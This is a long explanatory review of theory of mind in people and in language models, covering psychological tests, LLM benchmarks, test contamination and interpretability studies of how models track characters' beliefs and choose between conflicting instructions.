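These accounts don't fully explain why people follow each other's thoughts easily in a fast conversation, yet find reasoning about beliefs demanding in experiments, even as adults. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009), Apperly and Butterfill proposed that people have two systems, one fast but limited and the other slow but flexible. The slow system develops later and draws on language and general reasoning.

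Apperly and Butterfill model their account on how people judge number. Infants of 14 months who see three objects go into a box tend to search for all three, but if they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who have no time to count are also precise only up to three or four. Counting has no such limit, but it takes years to learn and some effort to do. Apperly and Butterfill call a characteristic failure of this kind a signature limit, and they use it to tell which system someone is using.

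For beliefs, the fast system might record only where a person last came across an object. That is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble, but not where someone will look for an eraser if they know there is a die in a box but don't know that the die is also an eraser. Children generally fail problems like this until they are five or six. On the two-systems account, which Low (2016) also sets out, adults keep the fast system, so they should show its limits when they respond without thinking.

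The account may also explain some surprising results with infants. In a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-olds saw an actor watch a slice of watermelon go into a green box. While she couldn't see, the slice moved to a yellow box. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, as if they had expected her to try the green one. But attempts to repeat such experiments have had mixed results. When one team reran its own similar experiment with a larger sample of two-year-olds, the children did not reliably anticipate the actor's movements even when no belief was involved. If the infant findings don't hold up, the case for a fast system will rest mainly on evidence from adults.

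### Inferring a belief from an action

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put the inference into mathematical form. An observer assumes that people plan more or less rationally, and works backwards from what someone did to the state of mind that would have led to it:

P(state | action) ∝ P(action | state) × P(state)

P(state) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to a state of mind before seeing the action. P(action | state) is the probability that someone in that state would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies these two probabilities for every possible state and then scales the results to add up to 1.

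Suppose a colleague needs a file that is in one of two drawers. You think there is a 30% chance she believes it is in the left drawer and a 70% chance she believes it is in the right one. People open the drawer they think holds the file 90% of the time and the other drawer 10% of the time. She opens the left drawer.

- She believes it is on the left: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- She believes it is on the right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
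- Probability that she believes it is on the left: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

Her action raises the probability from 30% to about 79%. The increase depends on what else could explain the action. If the left drawer also holds the stapler, so that people who believe the file is on the right still open the left drawer 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 49%. An observer therefore has to consider beliefs and desires together.

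Baker and colleagues tested the approach with animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of several possible goals. Their model penalises each step, so the figure usually takes the shortest route. A detour therefore suggests that it is heading somewhere else or has changed its mind. People's judgments about the goals fitted this kind of model well. But the experiments covered only goals. The figure could see the whole maze, so the model assumed its beliefs were correct. Baker and colleagues had only proposed extending the model to false beliefs.

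A 2017 study by Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added beliefs to the formula. In one scene, a student walks past a Korean food truck to check a parking spot he can't see from where he started, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he was hoping for a third, Mexican truck, which never appears. The formula leads to the same conclusion, since the extra walk would make little sense otherwise.

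The formula describes a good inference, given certain assumptions. It doesn't explain how the brain arrives at one, and nobody could check every possible state of mind. It also fits both theory and simulation, because an observer could estimate P(action | state) from general knowledge about people or by imagining what they themselves would do.

### Do the human tests measure one ability?

People's scores on different tests are often only weakly related, which suggests that the tests don't all measure one ability. In the Strange Stories test, people explain why a character said something that isn't literally true. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, they look at a photograph of someone's eyes and choose a word for what that person is thinking or feeling. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report an average correlation between the two of .089 across 27 samples. They are arguing against the tests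 and mostly collect failures, but other researchers find weak links too. Yeung and colleagues found 93 correlations between tests in the studies they reviewed, and about a third were .19 or lower, even though the reviewers counted only the highest figure when a study gave several.

Poor measurement could partly explain the weak correlations between tests. On about half of the tests with usable data, adults averaged more than 85% on at least one part, and when nearly everyone does well there is little variation to correlate. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave a range of tests to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. Scores varied widely on every test but hardly correlated in any of the three groups.

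Some theory-of-mind tests may not require a theory of mind. According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti suggested in 2020 that a valid test must require people to attribute a mental state to someone else and distinguish it from their own. False-belief tasks meet both conditions, but people may be able to name a facial expression without doing either.

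Language is another problem, as it was for the early written tests of social intelligence. According to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, vocabulary can account for more than three-quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores. Deaf children and children with language impairments are also more likely to fail false-belief tasks. This is one reason Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject the popular claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Many autistic people pass the tests, and those who fail may have had trouble with the language.

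Most tests also ask directly about a character's mind, so they don't show whether people would have thought about it unprompted. People score low on the few tests in Yeung and colleagues' review that measure this. In the Short Story Task, adults who read a story by Ernest Hemingway averaged 50% on questions about the characters' mental states. In the one study that reported a score for bringing up mental states spontaneously, the average was only 19%, though some people may have noticed more than they mentioned.

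### What to demand of a candidate

So a single correct answer about Sally is weak evidence that a child, an ape or a machine has a theory of mind. A tester should ask for three more things.

The candidate's inferences shouldn't depend on incidental details of wording, such as whether Sally is called Priya or whether the story mentions the box before the basket. But the tester has to check that a change in wording is harmless. Asking where Sally will look *first* hints that she will look in the wrong place, and the children who failed the true-belief task may have been responding sensibly to hints like this.

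A candidate's inferences should also fit its own predictions. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that the colleague believes the file is in the left drawer, and predicts that people open the drawer where they believe the file is 90% of the time. If it then observes her opening the left drawer and raises the chance to only 40%, it is not using the same model of her to infer beliefs as it uses to predict actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) applies this test and a more lenient one, in which the candidate only has to name a state of mind from which it would itself predict the action. A candidate can pass either test with a mistaken view of people, so the tester has to check accuracy separately.

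Finally, the inferences should carry over to new tasks with the same structure. Muchovej and colleagues built two such tasks. In one, a character can take fruit from a box nearby or from a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, the character can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Someone who dislikes oranges and believes the box holds only oranges should walk to the basket, and someone who dislikes romances and believes the earlier film is a romance should wait. A candidate that understands the first case should also handle the second. It would be unfair to demand equally good results on every test labelled theory of mind, since people don't do equally well on all of them either.

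In the fruit task, the nearby box is the right prediction in 85% of cases, so a candidate that always answers "box" would score 85% without considering what anyone believes. The cases in which the character should cross the room therefore matter most for scoring.

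## Can language models work out what others think?

Leading language models now answer most written questions about other people's beliefs correctly, and the classic false-belief stories are almost too easy for them. They are less reliable when a question has several right answers or when they have to track who saw what. Some models even make mistakes when every character's beliefs are true. Researchers disagree about whether these models have a patchy but usable theory of mind or have mostly learned how stories about false beliefs tend to end.

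### The argument over GPT-4

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the argument in early 2023 by reporting that language models had begun to pass false-belief tasks. The final version of his paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 newly written tasks. Each included true-belief controls and reversed versions, and a model got credit for a task only if it answered all of these correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while older models solved few or none. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language.

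Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had replied to the first version within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, a late version of GPT-3 still predicted that Sam would believe it was full of chocolate, although she could now see the popcorn. According to de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Ullman took such failures to mean that the model had no real understanding of the principle behind the tasks.

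The transparent-bag result is good evidence that the model recognised a familiar kind of story and supplied the usual ending. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind itself, because the model may have missed that people can see through transparent plastic. People also skim over details in stories they think they know.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with nearly 2,000 people on five kinds of task. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints, irony and stories about misleading remarks, but worse on faux pas. In cases like the one about Lisa and the new curtains, it tended to answer that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, GPT-4 answered correctly, so it could make the inference but usually didn't commit to it.

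### Two large benchmarks

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025, on 8,513 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 46 types of task, many of which psychologists devised for children. Every model answered each question five times with the four options in different orders, so a habit of picking the first option wouldn't help. Guessing would score 25%. Early models such as Llama 2 scored 45–55%, and the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80%.

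The models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal remarks such as sarcasm, where most scores were between 80% and 95%. They did worst at working out what someone sees from another position, where the median score was about 20%. In one such task, four objects lie in the corners of a table, and the model has to say how they look to a person standing on the left.

A score below chance is striking, but the evidence behind it is narrow. This table task makes up 300 of the 500 questions about what people see, and the researchers created those 300 from five examples by swapping the names of the objects. They also told models to answer without reasoning, though most people would need a moment to picture the table rotated. The models may have had trouble with the geometry rather than with understanding other minds.

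A more informative task involves working out who knows what. In one item, Kazuha shows a picture of a maple tree and says that treasure lies under it. Ayaka and Shogun are watching, and Yoimiya is in the room but asleep. Shogun then leaves, Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha shows a picture of a cherry tree and says that treasure lies under it too. The question is who would dig under the maple tree.

The answer is Shogun and Ayaka, since Yoimiya slept through the announcement and Kokomi arrived after it. One wrong option pairs Yoimiya with Ayaka, and a model that tracked only who was in the room could easily choose it. GPT-5.1 got 62% of these questions right, compared with 96% of those about hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues report how often models were wrong on each type of task, but not which wrong options they chose.

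Children learn that seeing leads to knowing before they understand hidden emotions, so GPT-5.1 is weaker at the skill that children acquire first. Tong and colleagues suggest that models simulate theory of mind with patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. They may be right, but the comparison with children isn't quite fair, because tests for young children usually involve one or two people and a box, while the written item has five named characters, two announcements and people coming and going. GPT-5.1 may be able to infer that people who are asleep miss what happens, but still lose track of who was asleep. That would also be a serious weakness in an assistant that has to remember which colleagues were on which email.

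The questions are another possible source of error. GPT-5.1 drafted most of them, and pairs of human annotators then answered them independently. The two annotators agreed only 71% of the time on questions about how a person who lacks sight or hearing would misidentify an object. Models averaged about 50% on this type, and some of their errors may still come from unclear wording, even though the team revised or discarded faulty questions.

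*ZenGen* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark, SoMBench, and tests newer models on it. Its 3,481 questions cover 71 types of task, from beliefs and intentions to negotiation and norms. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 20 models, with 72.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 69.4% and GPT-5.5 with 69.1%. A small Qwen model came last with 42.7%.

Claude Opus 4.8's average score depends on how difficult the team chose to make the test, so it doesn't mean that the model misreads people more than a quarter of the time. Just over half the questions are harder variants of other questions, and the team selected these variants partly because several models had got them wrong. This is a sensible way to tell strong models apart. The ranking also compares the models only with one another. On *ToMBench* (2024), an older benchmark, the best model in the same team's tests scored at least 90% on about half of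 the reported measures.

The format of the question made a large difference. When models had to choose a single answer, they averaged 94%. When several answers were right and a model had to select all of them and nothing else, they averaged 56%. (These figures don't quite fit the rest of the paper. Weighted by the number of questions, the averages for the four formats give an overall mean of about 69%, but the published model scores allow at most 61%. The order of the formats is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.)

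Selecting every right answer is a strict test, since a model that misses one option gets the whole question wrong, but it is closer to what social situations require. The director who wants the salary figures may be in a hurry, wrong about who owns the file and annoyed with the finance lead all at once, and an assistant that notices only the hurry will write the wrong reply.

Desire is one of the easiest areas for models in CogToM, but it was the hardest in a comparison of six areas on SoMBench. The two benchmarks probably test different things under the same name. In one CogToM question, Luna wants hotpot, and the model has to work out where she would take her family if the choice were hers. SoMBench includes questions about the deeper motive behind a desire, on which models averaged 42%. They did about as badly at detecting inconsistent beliefs, at 41%. Readers therefore can't tell much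 from a score for "desire" or "belief" without looking at the questions.

Both benchmarks mostly concern individuals or small groups. *GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text understand how groups behave as a whole. Leading models did significantly worse than people.

### A game about what the partner knows

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the questions with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. To win, they need a Schelling point, an option that each player can expect the other to find obvious. The term is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often coordinate this way.

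Suppose, to make up an example, that one player is a baker and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bread", "scalpel", "gloves" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "gloves", which suits both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no way of knowing that "bread" or "gloves" would suit the partner, and the baker can take this into account.
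- If neither knows, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either profession.

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows, so neither has to guess at that.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the second, where only one player knew the other's profession, most other models made that choice in just 20–30% of games. Typically, the better-informed player made the mistake. In the example, the baker would choose "bread" or "gloves", as if the surgeon knew their partner was a baker. The player had all the facts but failed to allow for what the partner didn't know, so this is strictly an error about another mind.

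Most models failed almost completely when neither player knew the other's profession, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about the partner's knowledge. However, Rocca and colleagues derived the expected answers by argument, and the one for this case is debatable. A baker who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner works in medicine, and would then have a good reason to choose "gloves".

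The second condition is more convincing, but the study is small. It has only ten scenarios, all generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also the only frontier model among the fourteen tested. It is unclear whether other leading models would do as well. The result does show that at least one model can take into account what its partner doesn't know when making a choice, in a format very different from the Sally-Anne test.

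### Does writing out the reasoning help?

Reasoning models learn to write out their reasoning mostly by training on mathematics and programming problems, but writing out the steps could also help them work out what others believe. A model that first lists what Sam can see is less likely to overlook that the bag is transparent.

De Haan and colleagues gave reasoning models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude, psychological tests that included first- and second-order false beliefs, seven Strange Stories and a test with beliefs nested several levels deep. They also wrote new tasks based on the principles behind Ullman's alterations, because the originals had been public for years and newer models might have trained on them. A model had to give the right reasons as well as the right answer to get full credit.

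The reasoning models coped better with changes in wording and with altered stories. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to more reliable use of an existing ability rather than a new kind of social reasoning. They draw on research which found that the training behind these models mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. A model that used to get a story right in four attempts out of ten might now do so in nine. On this account, it would still fail on kinds of story it had never got right.

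Nine right answers out of ten are a great improvement for someone who uses the model, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting how the model will handle an unfamiliar situation, but there is little evidence about it. Claude was the only model that the researchers could run both with and without reasoning, and comparisons between different models also reflect differences in size, training data and much else.

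The word game suggests that reasoning helps only some models. When Rocca and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, pairs were less likely to choose the same word by accident, but only the most capable models succeeded more often. The weaker ones often contradicted the instructions about who knew what. A model that can't keep track of those facts has more chances to confuse them when it reasons for longer.

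### When nobody is mistaken

High scores on false beliefs prove little unless a model also passes the true-belief controls, in which the character watches the object move.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested both in 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere, and a second character moves it while the first is either watching or away. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence rather than a question, and compared the probabilities it gave the two locations as the next word. The sentence took one of two forms, such as "John thinks the wine is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the".

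Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Much of this was due to the word "thinks". With "thinks", the models were more likely to be right when John had missed the move and wrong when he had seen it. With "goes to get", the pattern reversed.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People who know that Bo went to the store will usually say that Alex *knows* he went. If they say that Alex *thinks* he went, they hint that Alex may be wrong. A model trained on millions of such sentences may learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs. Given "Anna thinks the meeting is at three", it might wrongly conclude that the meeting is at another time.

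People respond to the hint too. Adults found the true-belief versions somewhat harder than the false-belief ones, on which they scored 83%. The four-year-olds in Schidelko and Rakoczy's experiment may have suspected a trick for similar reasons. But the difference was much larger in the models, and the hint hardly justifies a wrong answer when the story states that John watched someone move the wine. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that patterns tied to words like "thinks" can help or disrupt whatever reasoning the models do about beliefs, but they don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind.

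It is unclear how far this applies to the leading commercial models. In Kosinski's test, GPT-4 solved three-quarters of the tasks even though solving a task also required passing the true-belief controls, so not all models fail this way.

In this study, versions trained for reasoning were more sensitive to the word "thinks" than versions trained only to follow instructions. This need not contradict the claim that reasoning makes models more robust, because the test measured the probability of the next word, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning before they answered. Training for reasoning may make a model's immediate answer more sensitive to "thinks", and written reasoning may then correct that answer.

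### Do inferences and predictions fit together?

A model might pass all of these tests and still have no single, coherent picture of how people work. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this coherence with the fruit and film tasks. They ran the tests in November 2024 on a version from May of that year, which is now old.

In each task, GPT-4o had to predict what the character would do for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Muchovej and colleagues compared its predictions with those of several simple reasoners. In the fruit task, GPT-4o agreed most with the complete reasoner, which weighs what the character believes and wants against the effort of crossing the room. It predicted the distant basket in some of the cases where that was the right answer, so it wasn't just answering "box" every time.

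It agreed less well in the film task, where the second-best match was a reasoner that ignores beliefs. The two tasks have the same structure, but the predictions in one correlated at only .48 with the predictions in the other. GPT-4o's inferences about what the character believed correlated more strongly across the tasks, at .78, while its inferences about what the character wanted hardly correlated at all, at .18.

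This standard is strict. Someone who skips the earlier film has to wait another 85 minutes, while crossing a room takes seconds, so a sensible observer might not treat the wait and the walk alike. People might not match the ideal reasoner perfectly either. But GPT-4o was also inconsistent within a task, which is harder to excuse because the inconvenience hadn't changed. The mental states it inferred from an action often didn't fit its own predictions of how people in those states would act. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

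This conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4o, but it may not hold for models that write out their reasoning, which could check whether their inferences fit their predictions before answering. Repeating the test with current models would take little work and would be more informative than asking many more standard false-belief questions.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) also examines more than the final answer, which doesn't show whether a model worked out the beliefs that the answer depends on. Models had to extract the facts and beliefs in a story and then label them. Every model was better at extracting facts about the world than at extracting the characters' beliefs. Models also had particular trouble labelling which knowledge a character had access to. The question about the maple tree requires this skill, and GPT-5.1 was weak at it too.

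### What leaked test items could explain

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the items researchers later test it on, or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. The story of Sally and her marble appears in textbooks, research papers and many web pages, so any training set drawn from a large part of the internet contains it many times. *ToMBench* therefore avoids existing psychological tests and uses only items written from scratch.

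Changing the names and objects in a false-belief story doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a model can learn the plot as well as the wording.

| Result | What contamination could do |
|---|---|
| Scores of 90% and more on long-established tasks | Raise them considerably, so these are the least trustworthy successes |
| GPT-5.1's 62% on who knows what | Raise it, so contamination is an unlikely reason for the low score |
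| Best score of 72% on SoMBench | Little so far, since the questions were new, but it could raise the scores of later models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's success in the word game | Probably little, because the right word depends on what each player knows |
| Sturdier answers from reasoning models | Raise them somewhat, because the new tasks follow principles that Ullman had published |
| Failures on true-belief stories | Cause them, if a model has learned to expect that someone will be mistaken |
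| GPT-4o's weak match between the fruit and film tasks | Widen the gap, if the fruit task is more familiar |

Contamination usually makes models look better than they are, but it can also make them fail. The transparent bag is the clearest example, since a model that hadn't been trained on stories about mislabelled containers might have taken more account of the bag being transparent. Something similar could explain the true-belief failures, if models had learned that moving an object in a story usually leaves somebody with a false belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of two of the model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and didn't find their test stories. This rules out copied answers for those two families, but the models could still have learned the pattern from other stories.

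The fruit task involves a box and a basket, like the story of Sally and Anne, whereas a foreign film festival is an unusual setting for a theory-of-mind test. Muchovej and colleagues may therefore have made the fruit task more familiar than they intended. If so, part of the difference in GPT-4o's performance between the two tasks reflects its training data.

Researchers can lower these risks by keeping some questions private, writing new ones for each round of tests and including controls in which the familiar ending is wrong. SoMBench will need these safeguards soon because, although its questions were new to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, developers may collect them from the web when they train later models. A score of 90% from one of those models will count as progress only if the model does about as well on unpublished questions.

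## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief?

Two models can give the same answers about Sally and her marble, one by tracking who saw what and the other by using a shortcut. True-belief controls expose some shortcuts, but testers can't think of every story in which a shortcut would fail. Some researchers therefore look inside the models. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, because the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights of their leading models private.

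### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, its activity at that token, and each layer changes these numbers a little. Units called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that detects a belief from this activity. Researchers run the model on many stories, record its activity and fit the formula to separate stories in which a character is right from those in which the character is wrong. If the formula also works on new stories, the activity contains information about whether the character is right. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found that they could detect beliefs from the perspectives of different agents. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports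 similar results for models that process video as well as text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes evidence that these internal records of belief become more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions. But the record of a character's belief is still fragile, like the models' answers. Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter disturb it, while the record of the facts stays fairly stable.

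A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a signal can be readable and still have no effect on the output (*Representation Without Control*, 2026). Researchers test for an effect with an intervention. They run the model on two stories, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and let it finish its answer. If that part carries the character's belief, the answer should change in a way they can predict.

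### A story about beer and coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interventions to work out a whole procedure for tracking beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because he has no information about the cup.

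When the model processes the word "coffee", the question hasn't come yet. According to Prakash and colleagues, it stores labels with the word that let it find the word again later, a pattern they call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and a matching half in the owner's pocket. For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are:

1. The activity at each name and object records its place in the story. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second (layers 20–34).
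2. The activity at "coffee" takes in copies of the labels "second character" and "second object", next to a label of its own, "second drink". This binds Carla, the cup and the coffee together (layers 33–38).
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their labels also travel to the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer (by layer 34).
4. Attention matches these labels with the copies at "coffee" and brings back "second drink". The last token now holds a label for the answer, but not the answer itself (layers 34–52).
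5. A second lookback uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee" (layers 52–56).

The matching is arithmetic. An attention head turns the activity at the last token into a list of numbers q, and the activity at each earlier token into a list k. How much it takes from an earlier token is proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The product q · k is large when the two lists point in a similar direction, so matching labels let the head pull in whatever the model has stored beside them.

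The most convincing evidence is that copying activity from one story into another can make the model give an answer that is wrong in both. Prakash and colleagues paired the original story with one in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, then copied the activity at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. From layers 34–52, it answered "beer". This fits the procedure, because at that stage the last token holds only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that simply associated Carla with a drink would not be expected to answer "beer".

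### When Bob can see Carla

The researchers then added that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. In their account, the model gives the sentence about who sees whom its own label, and later tokens carry a copy of that label. Between about layers 24 and 31, the model uses the copy to look back at the sentence and bring forward information about Carla.

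To test this, Prakash and colleagues copied the model's activity from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying only the activity for the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer at layers 10–23, and copying only the activity for the question and what follows it worked after layer 31. In between, neither worked alone, but copying both did, as expected if the model has to match information from the two places. They suspect that the lookback retrieves Carla's place in the order of characters, which the model could then use to find what she knows, but they couldn't confirm this with only two characters.

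These experiments show that the models do more than supply a familiar ending. They are weaker evidence that the models track beliefs, because the characters in the restaurant are sometimes ignorant but never mistaken. In the basic story, a model only needs a record of who did what, and it could use the same kind of record to track who owns which coat. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the model didn't have to supply that rule. The team analysed only three models, chosen because they did well, and only the questions those models answered correctly. On the same kind of story, the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B got 72% right without the sentences about who sees whom and 31% with them.

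Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same procedure on BigToM, an existing benchmark that does include false beliefs. However, the labels were in different parts of the activity for the two sets of stories. If models build a separate version of the procedure for each kind of text, that might help explain why they can handle one kind and fail on another.

### Keeping belief apart from fact

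*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models handle characters with false beliefs. A typical text states that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is actually red. The model has to keep track of both colours and give the right one for each question. The main experiments used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

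The models handled the colour and the point of view separately. One part of the activity holds a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. The researchers identified this part using questions about belief, but it also controlled answers about reality, at 87–95% of full strength. Another part, at the end of the question, selects between belief and fact. When the researchers copied this second part from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched from the cup's true colour to the one Anna believed it had. The colour from the other text never appeared. When they removed the belief-selecting part in OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

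A probe alone would have been misleading here. At the colour word, a probe could classify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the part of the activity there that controlled the answer did not differ between the two.

Steele and colleagues also tested whether models take account of what a character sees. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer in 99% of cases. They varied the order of events so that a model couldn't pass by repeating the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test, and three with 7 billion passed. The stories are very short, though, and the model only has to complete a sentence with a colour.

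In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had an AI research system design and run experiments on a similar problem. In one example, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on what people believe from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

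The "belief" head may only be copying, so this may not be a real division of labour between belief and fact. Los Angeles is the only place the example mentions, so a model that repeats it will be right about James. Having only one answer to copy can make a large difference to scores. When Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one person thinks another thinks, it scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.

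### Which abilities come first in training

The developers of the OLMo and Pythia models publish versions saved at many points during training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these versions to study when the models learn to track beliefs, which the paper calls mentalizing. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers also tested situation modelling, which means keeping track of plain facts such as where the object was at the start and who moved it. They measured which word the model gave a higher probability, rather than its internal activity, so the study shows the order of learning but not the mechanism.

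Models needed both many parameters and a lot of training text to track beliefs. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 4–5 trillion tokens. Those with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved late in training, but the one with 1 billion did not. In the 13-billion-parameter model, situation modelling generally improved earlier than mentalizing and reached a higher level. This is the order to expect if the model uses the facts of a scene to work out what people believe about it.

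The model's answers were inconsistent, however. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is, but the largest OLMo 2 model favoured the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks", and was more likely to complete it that way when David had missed the move. It also couldn't reliably identify who had put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta. A reader who understood why David was mistaken would know that he had put it there.

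Late in the first stage of training, this model suddenly got better at false-belief cases where the final sentence didn't contain "thinks" and worse at true-belief cases where it did. A general shift towards naming the garage would produce both changes, so the improvement may not mean the model had become better at tracking David's belief. Later training to follow instructions markedly improved its performance on those false-belief cases again, but didn't remove the effect of "thinks".

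Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same effect in 17 models. They traced it through OLMo 2's training and found that it arises while the model is still learning to predict text. They also isolated a direction in the models' activity linked to the word "think". By changing the activity along this direction, they showed that it drives the models' answers in false-belief stories, so some apparent belief tracking is a response to that verb.

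This is compatible with the lookback mechanism, because the same model could both track who knows what and respond to the verb. Prakash and colleagues' questions all contain "believe", so they can't show how the tracking and the response to the verb interact. Steele and colleagues found that, in one model, the part that selects beliefs also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't tied to a single verb. However, all these verbs can hint that the person is wrong.

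### Which instruction wins

Researchers have also started looking for internal signals related to authority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible demands, such as a bulleted list and a numbered one. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe applied just before the model began to answer could predict with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow.

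That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a formula using only the type of conflict and the style of the two instructions was already right 80% of the time. The probe also predicts what the model is about to do, which is different from reading a record of who has the right to instruct it.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome in four types of conflict. They fitted a probe for each, averaged the four, and pushed the model's activity in the resulting direction. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 16%, and caused refusals and repetition. As with Anna's cup, the signal that was easiest to read wasn't the one that controlled the answer. The intervention was tested on one small model and four disputes about format and wording, so we can't tell from it whether a model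 would keep a record of a director's authority over a salary file.

### Longer texts and larger models

Most of this research uses texts of a few sentences and answers of a word or two. In the restaurant example, the labels only have to distinguish a first character from a second. An assistant that reads a month of office email has to keep track of dozens of people and which messages each received. The same procedure might work there, or it might fail once there are too many labels to keep apart.

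The models are also mostly small or old. The largest in these studies, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) studies beliefs about beliefs in newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It hides one paragraph of a story at a time from the part of the model that produces the answer, to see which paragraphs the answer depends on. It also separates out questions that allow a shortcut. If John is right about what Mary believes, a model can correctly answer a question about what he thinks she believes without considering him.

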